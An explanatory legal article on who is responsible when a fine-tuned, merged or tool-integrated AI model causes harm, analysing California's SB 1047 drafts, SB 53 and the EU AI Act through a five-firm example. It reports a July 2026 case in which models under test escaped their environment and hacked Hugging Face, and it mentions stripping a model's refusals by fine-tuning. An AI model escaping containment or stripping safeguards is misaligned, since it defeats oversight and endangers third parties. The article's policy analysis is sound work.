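# When harm from a modified or embedded AI model counts against its original developer

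## What are modified and embedded AI models, and in what sense can harm count against the first developer?

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come from training on large amounts of data. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, but many people copy these models, train them further for their own purposes, or build them into products such as coding assistants and medical chatbots. If the result harms someone, at least two parties contributed to it. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to write rules about which of them is responsible, and courts can also decide this under the long-standing general law of damages.

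The original developer is whoever trained the model that a later model or system is based on. A modifier is anyone else who changes that model. An integrator builds a model into other software, and may do so without changing the model.

### Models, weights and compute

Most leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the network can write working code or answer questions about chemistry. These learned abilities are stored in the weights, so anyone with the weights file and the hardware to run it has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for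 models that can perform many kinds of task, from producing text and images to operating a computer, and the new laws mostly concern these models.

Lawmakers often measure the effort of training by the number of arithmetic steps the computers carry out, called floating-point operations (FLOP). California's threshold for the largest models is 10^26 FLOP. This much computation is expensive, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A modifier avoids nearly all of that expense. The legal difficulty arises because one company pays to develop the abilities and thousands of others can adapt them.

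### How one model becomes another

The simplest case is an unmodified copy. Some original developers publish their model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. They cannot recall it afterward. Its safeguards are also easier to remove, and people can run it without being monitored, so misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so a copy gets out only by agreement, theft or accident.

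Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. Like the original training, it adjusts the model's weights in response to examples, but it usually needs much less compute because the model can already process and generate text. For example, a supplier to hospitals might fine-tune a model on clinical notes.

Someone can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, which a later developer could modify to override that training. Fine-tuning is one way to do this. The filters are separate software, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

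Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single set, in the simplest version by averaging the corresponding numbers. It takes hardly any compute, and the resulting model has several parents and possibly several original developers. In distillation, one model, often a smaller one, trains on the outputs of another and picks up much of its ability without receiving any of its weights. A person can therefore distil a model they have never possessed by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Copies, fine-tunes, merges and distilled models together form a model's lineage, although distilled models are related to the original through behaviour rather than shared weights.

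An integrator can build a model into a product without changing its weights. Engineers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, and connect it to tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. With an email tool, for example, a model that could only draft emails can also send them. If the resulting system can act in the world with limited human oversight, it is an AI agent.

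Whether that last step "changes the model" depends on the definition. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another actor's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques, and they exclude people who use a model as it is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, used an equally broad term, "post-training modification", for any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and integration into other software. Under either definition, an integrator who adds tools has made a modification, even if the model's weights stay the same.

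These changes matter for responsibility because they can increase the danger by making a model more capable or weakening its protections, whether or not the person making the change intends this. Williams and colleagues point out that a legitimate improvement can also be useful for causing harm. They add that the modifier may know too little about the model to judge the risk of a change, while the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change that others will make. A rule that puts all the responsibility on either one therefore puts it on someone who lacks some of the relevant information.

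### Which laws are in force

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against disasters. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill is still worth reading closely because it contains a detailed attempt to set out what happens when someone copies, fine-tunes or embeds a large model.

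Its narrower successor, SB 53, is in force. Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, as La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* reports. SB 53 relies on publication and reporting, and the unofficial copy of its text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains no general duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets out the duties. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already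 on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### Duties, thresholds and damages

People who ask whether harm "counts against" a developer can mean three separate things.

They may be asking about duties, meaning whether the law calls this person the developer or provider of the model that did the harm. That determines who had to test, document, publish or report, and most of those duties exist before anything goes wrong. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer", meaning someone who trains a model above the compute line, must publish basic information about each new model on release and report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Under the EU Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with further duties for the most capable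 models. If the law makes a modifier the new developer or provider, at least some of these duties pass to the modifier.

They may instead be asking whether the harm is large enough, and of the right kind, to meet a threshold in a statute. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

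SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or the model's use or deployment, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. Thirty deaths and 25 serious injuries in one incident would exceed the 50-person threshold, but two unrelated incidents with 30 deaths each would not. A cyberattack on a power grid that did $600 million of damage and hurt nobody would have been large enough for SB 1047 but is too small for SB 53.

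Harm that exceeds one of these figures does not by itself make anyone pay. Under SB 1047, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters of at least that size. Once a developer had broken the rules, the Attorney General could seek penalties over much smaller injuries, along with damages. SB 53 uses its figure to define the risks that large developers must assess and one type of incident that developers must report. Its penalties, at most $1 million per violation, apply to large developers that fail to publish or report as required, mislead the public, or depart from their own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for them.

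The remaining meaning is damages, or whether the developer must compensate the victim. No casualty threshold applies here, so a single death can support a claim even though it falls far short of 50. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits in California state courts in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults allegedly harmed by OpenAI's chatbot. The claims included wrongful death. Both California texts leave existing law in place, so a company that has met every duty in SB 53 can still lose a damages case.

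### One attack, several answers

An attack in July 2026 shows how much these meanings can differ. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the intruder accessed no customer content except five datasets.

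OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, so a developer's duties applied to OpenAI if they applied to anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, because short of a catastrophe, the statute makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported either. But Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe.

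On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack. His office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how the company ran its tests (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit rests on public nuisance and on the state's law against unfair business practices, neither of which has a 50-person or billion-dollar minimum. It asks for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation proven. The penalties would go to the state, and IBTimes UK lists no damages for Hugging Face among the demands. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

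The threshold may change. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to widen the reporting rules to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That would change what developers must report, but not who owes compensation to whom.

### Five firms

The Hugging Face case was simple in one respect, since nobody else had changed the models. Suppose instead that Firm A trains a large general-purpose model and other firms build on it. Firms B1, B2 and B3 each fine-tune it, using very different amounts of compute. Firm C builds it into an agent product with tools, without changing the weights. Later, a product from one of these other firms contributes to some harm, and the victims and the authorities consider whether Firm A is responsible.

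| Firm | What it does | Compute used | Assumed cost | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the model | 2×10^26 FLOP | $200 million | 100% |
| B1 | Fine-tunes A's model | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 0.5% |
| B2 | Fine-tunes A's model | 2×10^25 FLOP | $20 million | 10% |
| B3 | Fine-tunes A's model | 4×10^25 FLOP | $40 million | 20% |
| C | Builds A's model into an agent with tools | None for training | None for training | 0% |

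The costs assume a price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, which is implied by SB 1047's definition of a new large model as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $100 million. Actual prices vary by supplier and year, so the bill used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The assumption matters only for rules based on dollars as well as operations.

The table does not show what any of the firms was trying to do. B1 might have spent its $1 million removing every refusal Firm A had trained into the model, and B3 might have spent its $40 million improving the model's Norwegian. Firm C spent nothing on training, but its customers have a system that can open files, run code and send messages, which Firm A's model could not do on its own.

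## Which fine-tuned models did California's SB 1047 leave with the original developer?

Under SB 1047, Firm A would have been responsible for some of the models that other firms made from its own, but the drafts differed on which ones. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the bill's introduction on 7 February 2024 and the enrolled bill, the text that both houses passed. Legislators rewrote the rule for copied and fine-tuned models three times in those seven months. The last rewrite seems to have left an unintended gap.

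### The first drafts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or one of similar ability. It defined a "derivative model" as any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the second definition. The amount of fine-tuning made no difference, so a firm could have spent more on retraining a model than the original developer spent on building it and still have had a derivative.

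Most of the duties applied to developers of covered models that were not derivatives. B1, B2, B3 and C were therefore exempt from those duties, and Firm A had to consider all of them in advance. Under the California Legislature's draft of 8 April, the original developer needed reasonable safeguards, before any widespread use, to prevent people from using a derivative to cause a critical harm. It also had to set "reasonable requirements" for developers of derivatives. Testing only the original model was not enough, because a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

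The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for downstream uses they had no control over, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, records the objection.

### A quarter of the original compute, then a fixed number

The California Legislature's draft of 5 June met part of that objection by limiting the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuned models. A model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Firm A used 2×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold for its model was 5×10^25. B3 used 4×10^25, or 20 percent, so Firm A remained responsible for B3's model along with the other three.

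The same draft narrowed the definition of a covered model to those that cost more than $100 million to train, as well as using more than 10^26 FLOP. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, considered this a severe loss because the earlier wording had also covered cheaper models of similar ability.

A percentage threshold is awkward to apply because the modifier has to know how much compute the original developer used. The June draft therefore required original developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the threshold. The draft also failed to provide for models fine-tuned past it. Suppose a sixth firm had fine-tuned Firm A's model with 6×10^25 FLOP. The result would no longer have counted as Firm A's model, but the sixth firm's own compute would have fallen short of the 10^26 FLOP needed for a covered model. Unless Firm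 A's compute counted towards the new model's total, neither firm would have been responsible for it under the draft.

Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dealt with that problem by replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP. A model fine-tuned with at least that much compute became a new covered model, and the firm that fine-tuned it became its developer. A model fine-tuned with less remained a derivative. B3 would have easily exceeded the threshold.

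The committee also closed a loophole by making the original developer responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original developer owned and operated them, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines, and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The committee doubted its own threshold of 3×10^25 operations. The original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. OpenAI's own guidance said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour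 at 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. The comparison is limited because OpenAI was describing any noticeable change, while the bill was about mass casualties. Still, it gave the committee reason to think that the right threshold might be much lower. From 2027, the bill let a state body revise the compute figures by regulation, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold.

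Because the fine-tuning threshold was a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP rather than a percentage of the original training compute, developers of the largest models would have stopped being responsible for a fine-tuned version after a proportionally smaller change. The threshold equals 30 percent of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, 15 percent for Firm A's model, and 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

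### The $10 million floor

The 3 July draft kept the fixed number, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the derivative rule at that time without a dollar figure. The rule gained one in August. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described that month's amendments as an effort to make the bill more palatable to the technology industry. One amendment concerned people building on open-weight models, who feared that the bill would make them regulated developers.

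Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of compute would have no obligations as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. The amendments also required one person to do all the fine-tuning that counted toward the threshold. Otherwise, someone who downloaded a model of unknown history might have crossed the threshold by adding a small amount of training. Calvin thought ordinary legal principles would stop several firms from splitting a run between them to stay under it.

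The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate approved it the next day.

### The definitions that passed

Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers estimated the cost themselves. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the FLOP thresholds, while the dollar thresholds rose only with inflation.

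A "covered model derivative" was any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy changed after training in some way unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

SB 1047 defined a "developer" as whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, either by training a new model or by fine-tuning an existing one above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Someone who made only a derivative was not a developer and had almost no duties under the bill.

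Firm A was plainly a developer. B3's fine-tuning used 4×10^25 FLOP and cost $40 million, which passed both tests, so B3 became the developer of a new covered model. B2's fine-tuning used 2×10^25 FLOP, too little to create a new covered model, but it cost $20 million and so fell under the clause on fine-tuned copies, which left B2's model a derivative of Firm A's. Firm C's agent was also a derivative of Firm A's model on two grounds, because Firm C had given the model tools and combined it with other software.

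B1's fine-tuning run used 10^24 FLOP and cost $1 million. The run was too small to create a covered model, and it also falls outside the clause on fine-tuned copies, which requires a cost above $10 million. Read literally, the bill therefore treats B1's model as neither a covered model nor a derivative, even though B1 changed Firm A's model far less than B2 did.

### An accident of drafting?

The history of the clauses suggests a mistake. In June the two definitions fitted together, because fine-tuning at or above 3×10^25 FLOP made a covered model and fine-tuning up to that amount made a derivative. The enrolled bill added nearly identical wording about a cost above $10 million to both. In the definition of a covered model, that wording keeps small fine-tuners from becoming developers, as Calvin described. In the definition of a derivative, it excludes fine-tunes that cost $10 million or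 less. A clause covering copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, *or* at a cost of no more than $10 million, would have left no gap. Another sign that nobody matched the clauses closely is that the bill adjusted the $10 million for inflation only in the covered-model definition.

Supporters of the bill described the rule as though it had no gap. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a reading of the whole bill, thezvi wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million "are the responsibility of the original developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, also written by supporters, defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Law firms disagreed on what the clause required. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) included the bill's "exceeds $10 million" condition. The legal blog Inside Global Tech described fine-tuned derivatives as needing *at least*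 3×10^25 FLOP, where the bill has "not exceeding". Under that version, B3's model would have been a derivative and B2's would not.

The gap grows as computing gets cheaper. Suppose Firm A trained its model at the assumed price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, and the price had fallen to 25 cents by the time the others began fine-tuning. B3's 4×10^25 FLOP would then cost exactly $10 million. A covered model had to cost more than $10 million, so B3 would not be a developer. Its run would also exceed the derivative clause's limit of 3×10^25 FLOP. B2's run would cost $5 million and fall into the gap too.

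| Firm | First drafts | 5 June draft | Late June and July | Enrolled bill | Enrolled bill, fine-tuning at a quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A | Neither definition | Neither definition |
| B2 | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A | Neither definition |
| B3 | Firm A | Firm A | B3 | B3 | Neither definition |
| C | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A | Firm A |

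*Whose responsibility each firm's model is, on the literal words of each draft.*

Once compute costs about 33 cents per 10^18 FLOP, 3×10^25 FLOP costs $10 million. No fine-tuning run could then stay within that FLOP limit and also cost more than $10 million, as the derivative clause required, so the clause would not make any fine-tuned model a derivative. thezvi expected 3×10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. The Government Operations Agency could have made the clause apply again by raising the FLOP limit, but models fine-tuned for less than $10 million would still have fallen outside it.

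### Whether the rest of the bill fills the hole

Several other provisions might have brought B1's model back in.

B1's version would be useless without software to run it, and a copy "combined with other software" was a derivative whatever it cost. A court could therefore have counted nearly every cheap fine-tune as a derivative once somebody put it into a product. But the same argument would also cover every expensive fine-tune, and the FLOP and dollar limits in the clause on fine-tuned copies would then have no effect. Courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes parts of it pointless.

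The definition of a covered model offers a neater way to reach the result supporters described, but it would again make the separate rule for fine-tuning redundant. The definition covers a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and B1's weights are the product of Firm A's 2×10^26 FLOP plus B1's own 10^24. If the two are added, B1's model is a covered model whose initial training Firm A performed, which makes Firm A its developer. The same calculation would also make B2's and B3's models covered models.

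The definition of critical harm seems the best argument for Firm A's responsibility. It covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or by a derivative, and Firm A's own model is a covered model. If B1 strips out that model's refusals for $1 million and somebody uses the result to build a weapon, Firm A's model has materially enabled the harm, because it supplied nearly all of the ability. Firm A's duty to take reasonable care to prevent such harm would apply directly, and a prosecutor would not need to show that B1's version has any status under the bill.

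Firm A also had to plan for B1 before training started. Its safety protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size or cost. The California Legislature also directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which would have encouraged a judge to prefer the supporters' reading to the literal one.

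So the hole would probably not have protected Firm A from a lawsuit over a catastrophe that B1's model caused. Its effect on duties that depended on the word "derivative" is less clear. If Firm A had fine-tuned its own model for $5 million and put the result on sale, the bill's literal wording would not have required Firm A to be able to shut that version down or to report the theft of its weights. That is close to the copying loophole that the Assembly committee thought it had closed in June.

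The wording also distinguished between methods of removing safeguards for no obvious reason. Removing Firm A's safeguards without any training, for example by switching off a filter or editing the weights directly, created a derivative even if the work cost nothing, whereas removing them with $1 million of fine-tuning did not.

### Duties that followed the model and duties that stopped at the door

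Some of Firm A's obligations applied to all derivatives of its model, including B2's. Others applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", which excluded B2's version because it was on B2's own machines, outside Firm A's control.

| Duty on Firm A | Derivatives anywhere | Only those Firm A controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care that they do not cause or materially enable critical harm | Yes | |
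| Test whether they pose an unreasonable risk, including after post-training modification | Yes | |
| Withhold release if there is an unreasonable risk that they will cause critical harm | Yes | |
| Protect them against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | | Yes |
| Be able to shut them down | | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | | Yes |

The bill also had a duty, for derivatives anywhere, to make their actions traceable to them.

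The split makes practical sense because Firm A can test a model before release and decide not to release it, but cannot patch, guard or turn off the weights once B2 has them. The early drafts ignored this and defined a "full shutdown" as stopping all copies and derivatives in anybody's possession. Open-source developers pointed out that only a company that kept its model on its own servers could promise that. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports the first attempt to address this objection, a 5 June exemption for models obtained under a licence open to all. The committee then simplified the definition to cover only derivatives the developer controlled. The *Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that this excluded copies others ran after an open-weight release.

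If a thief took B2's version, or that version began acting without instructions, Firm A had no duty to report the incident because it did not control the model. B2 had no duty either because it was not a developer, so the state might not have learned of the incident. thezvi, who defended the rule as generous to open models, conceded that nobody could shut down such a model if that ever became necessary.

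The original developer was also not entirely free of responsibility once a fine-tuner became the developer of a new model. The committee wrote that responsibility "switches over" to the fine-tuner at the threshold, and thezvi read the final bill the same way. These summaries simplified the bill. Firm A's testing still had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way, which describes B3's work exactly. Firm A's model might also have materially enabled a harm that B3's model caused. B3 would have borne the full set of duties as the developer of its own model, but Firm A could still have faced questions about what it released.

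The standard that Firm A had to meet also changed in August. Earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither a covered model nor a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. The final bill required reasonable care, which Calvin explained as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. He said the reason was that models can behave in unexpected ways. A court would have considered the quality of Firm A's safety protocol, whether Firm A followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously Firm A had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The change mattered a good deal for derivatives, because a firm can show that it tried the obvious fine-tunes but can't give much assurance about every possible one.

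### Harm that would have happened anyway

Another August amendment excluded harm from "critical harm" unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model or derivative had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. If the criminal could have made a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer did not enable the harm. Calvin presented the amendment as confirming what ordinary law would have held. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes this as a "but-for" test, in which the judge considers whether the harm would have occurred without the developer's actions.

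The bill's first draft had a similar test, which counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. In June the committee replaced that test with an exclusion for publicly available information. It was concerned that the test might have excused, for example, a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The August amendment brought back a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but applied it to the developer's own conduct.

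The exclusion would have helped Firm A little in the B1 case. Nobody can train a model comparable to a $200 million one for $1 million, so the dangerous version would not have existed without Firm A's release. Firm A would have had a better argument if another company's equally capable open-weight model had been available, because B1 could have stripped that model instead and the harm would still have followed. Neither Calvin's example nor any express rule in the bill covers this case. A strict but-for test could have excused every developer in a crowded market, because each could argue that the harm would have happened with another company's model. "Materially enabled" might have prevented this, since a model can contribute greatly to a harm even if a substitute was available, but the bill did not define the phrase.

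The word "storage" meant that harm could count against a developer that had not intended to share anything. If a thief took Firm A's weights from a badly protected server and fine-tuned them, Firm A's storage of the model could have enabled the harm. The bill had a separate exclusion for models combined with other software.

### Penalties and contracts

The Attorney General could seek civil penalties for an imminent threat to public safety as well as for actual harm. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For Firm A, which spent $200 million on compute, that came to $20 million and $60 million. If B2's derivative did the harm and Firm A had failed to take reasonable care, the calculation still started from Firm A's $200 million, regardless of the size of B2's modification. The maximum for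 B3 is less certain because the bill did not specify whether the cost of its covered model was the $40 million of fine-tuning alone or also included the original $200 million. The maximum for a first violation was therefore either $4 million or $24 million.

A $20 million penalty is small compared with a critical harm of $500 million. Developers faced greater potential liability from damages, which the bill did not cap and which could include punitive damages.

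Firm A could not have escaped liability through its licence. The bill voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or that shifted the liability to somebody else in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a clause requiring B2 to pay Firm A's penalties would have had no effect. The ban did not stop Firm A from requiring licensees to keep its safeguards in place. The April draft had made such requirements compulsory, but the committee removed that duty in June. If Firm A had set up a subsidiary to hold the risky models and shield itself, a court could have disregarded the arrangement and held the related companies jointly liable, provided that they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and the structure would frustrate recovery.

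### The veto

Governor Newsom's main objection, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, applies with some force to the rule on fine-tuning. B3, which spent $40 million improving its model's Norwegian, would have had to undergo audits, publish a safety protocol and submit annual statements to the Attorney General, while B1, which spent $1 million removing every refusal, would have had no obligations. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring Firm A to consider modifications like B1's before release. It did not cover a small, specialised model trained from scratch, however dangerous, or a small model distilled from Firm A's outputs, because the distilled model was not a copy.

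Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. For example, Firm C's agent would have been a derivative whether it drafted birthday cards or controlled a power station's valves, and Firm A would have owed the same duties in both cases. Reasonable care might have required different things in each case, but a court would have had to decide that afterwards. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to do so, and nobody had to decide how to classify B1's model.

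## Who answers for a fine-tuned model under California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed it?

SB 53 has no category of derivative models. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, replaces SB 1047's list of copies, fine-tunes and combinations, along with its cutoffs for fine-tuning, with a rule for adding up compute. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and sets no minimum cost. The total includes the original training run and the compute for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a model's weights to favour attempts that score well) or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

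The compute total is easy to apply when one company does all the training. If a company trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and then spends 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage crosses the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^26 does. The total is harder to apply when a different company does the later training, because SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", and the definition of that term can be read in two ways.

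### Two ways to count B1's compute

B1 used 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune Firm A's model. Adding Firm A's 2×10^26 FLOP brings the total to 2.01×10^26, about twice the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specification for such a model.

If inherited compute counts, B1 is a frontier developer, because fine-tuning is training and B1's fine-tuning produced a frontier model. The specification includes the rule for adding up compute, which starts from "the original training run" and does not require the fine-tuner to have performed that run. The words "the developer applies" describe only the later changes. The Legislature also wrote "a preceding foundation model", although "its preceding foundation model" would have limited the rule to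 a company's own earlier work. Like SB 1047, SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally.

If only B1's own compute counts, B1 falls short of the threshold by a factor of 100. The best argument for this reading is that the clause about what "the person has used" would otherwise be redundant. Training a frontier model already takes more than 10^26 FLOP, so if training one were enough, the definition could have stopped at "trained a frontier model." One could reply that the clause is needed for its phrase "intends to use," which covers a company that hasn't finished its training run. But this doesn't explain why the Legislature specified who must have used the compute.

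The practical consequences also favour counting only the firm's own compute. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so if inherited compute counted, a student who spent one dollar fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model could become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. In its findings, the Legislature says it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledges that their models may need further legislation later. If inherited compute counted, B1 would also need to know Firm A's compute to work out its own status, and SB 53 does not require Firm A to disclose it.

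Neither official documents nor outside commentators settle the point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill's targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". That hardly fits B1, but the analysis does not mention companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. The committee's July analysis summarises a definition with no rule on fine-tuning, so the sum seems to have entered the bill late. The law firm Goodwin (2025) leaves the sum out of its summary. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative but does not address whether the compute must all be one company's.

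| Firm | Compute the firm used | Compute behind its model | Frontier developer if inherited compute counts? | Frontier developer if only its own counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2×10^26 FLOP | 2×10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| B1 | 10^24 FLOP | 2.01×10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| B2 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 2.2×10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| B3 | 4×10^25 FLOP | 2.4×10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| C | None for training | 2×10^26 FLOP | No | No |

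Firm C is outside the definition either way because it has not trained anything. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and New York's equivalent impose obligations only on model developers.

Counting only a firm's own compute has a drawback too. B3 would have become the developer of a new model under SB 1047, but it would have no duties under SB 53. A modifier would take on duties only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, which would cost over $100 million at the assumed price. Some frontier models could have no frontier developer. If one company trained a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and another added 3×10^25, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither company would have used enough to qualify.

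### The $500 million test

The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, and only they can be fined. The July committee amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and later amendments raised it.

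The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Suppose B1 belongs to a hospital group with $600 million in revenue and fine-tuned the model on clinical notes. If inherited compute counts, a $1 million project makes the group a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework covering biological weapons and loss of control. If B1 is instead a ten-person start-up, it only has to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, and the state cannot fine it for failing to do either.

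Firm A could also fall below the revenue threshold if it were a start-up that had little revenue and paid for its $200 million training run with investors' money. It would then face no penalties under SB 53, no matter how many people modified its model.

### Must Firm A report harm done by B1's version?

Suppose B1 removes the model's refusals, and one of B1's customers uses the modified model to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so Firm A's duty to report depends on whether this incident pertains to one of its models.

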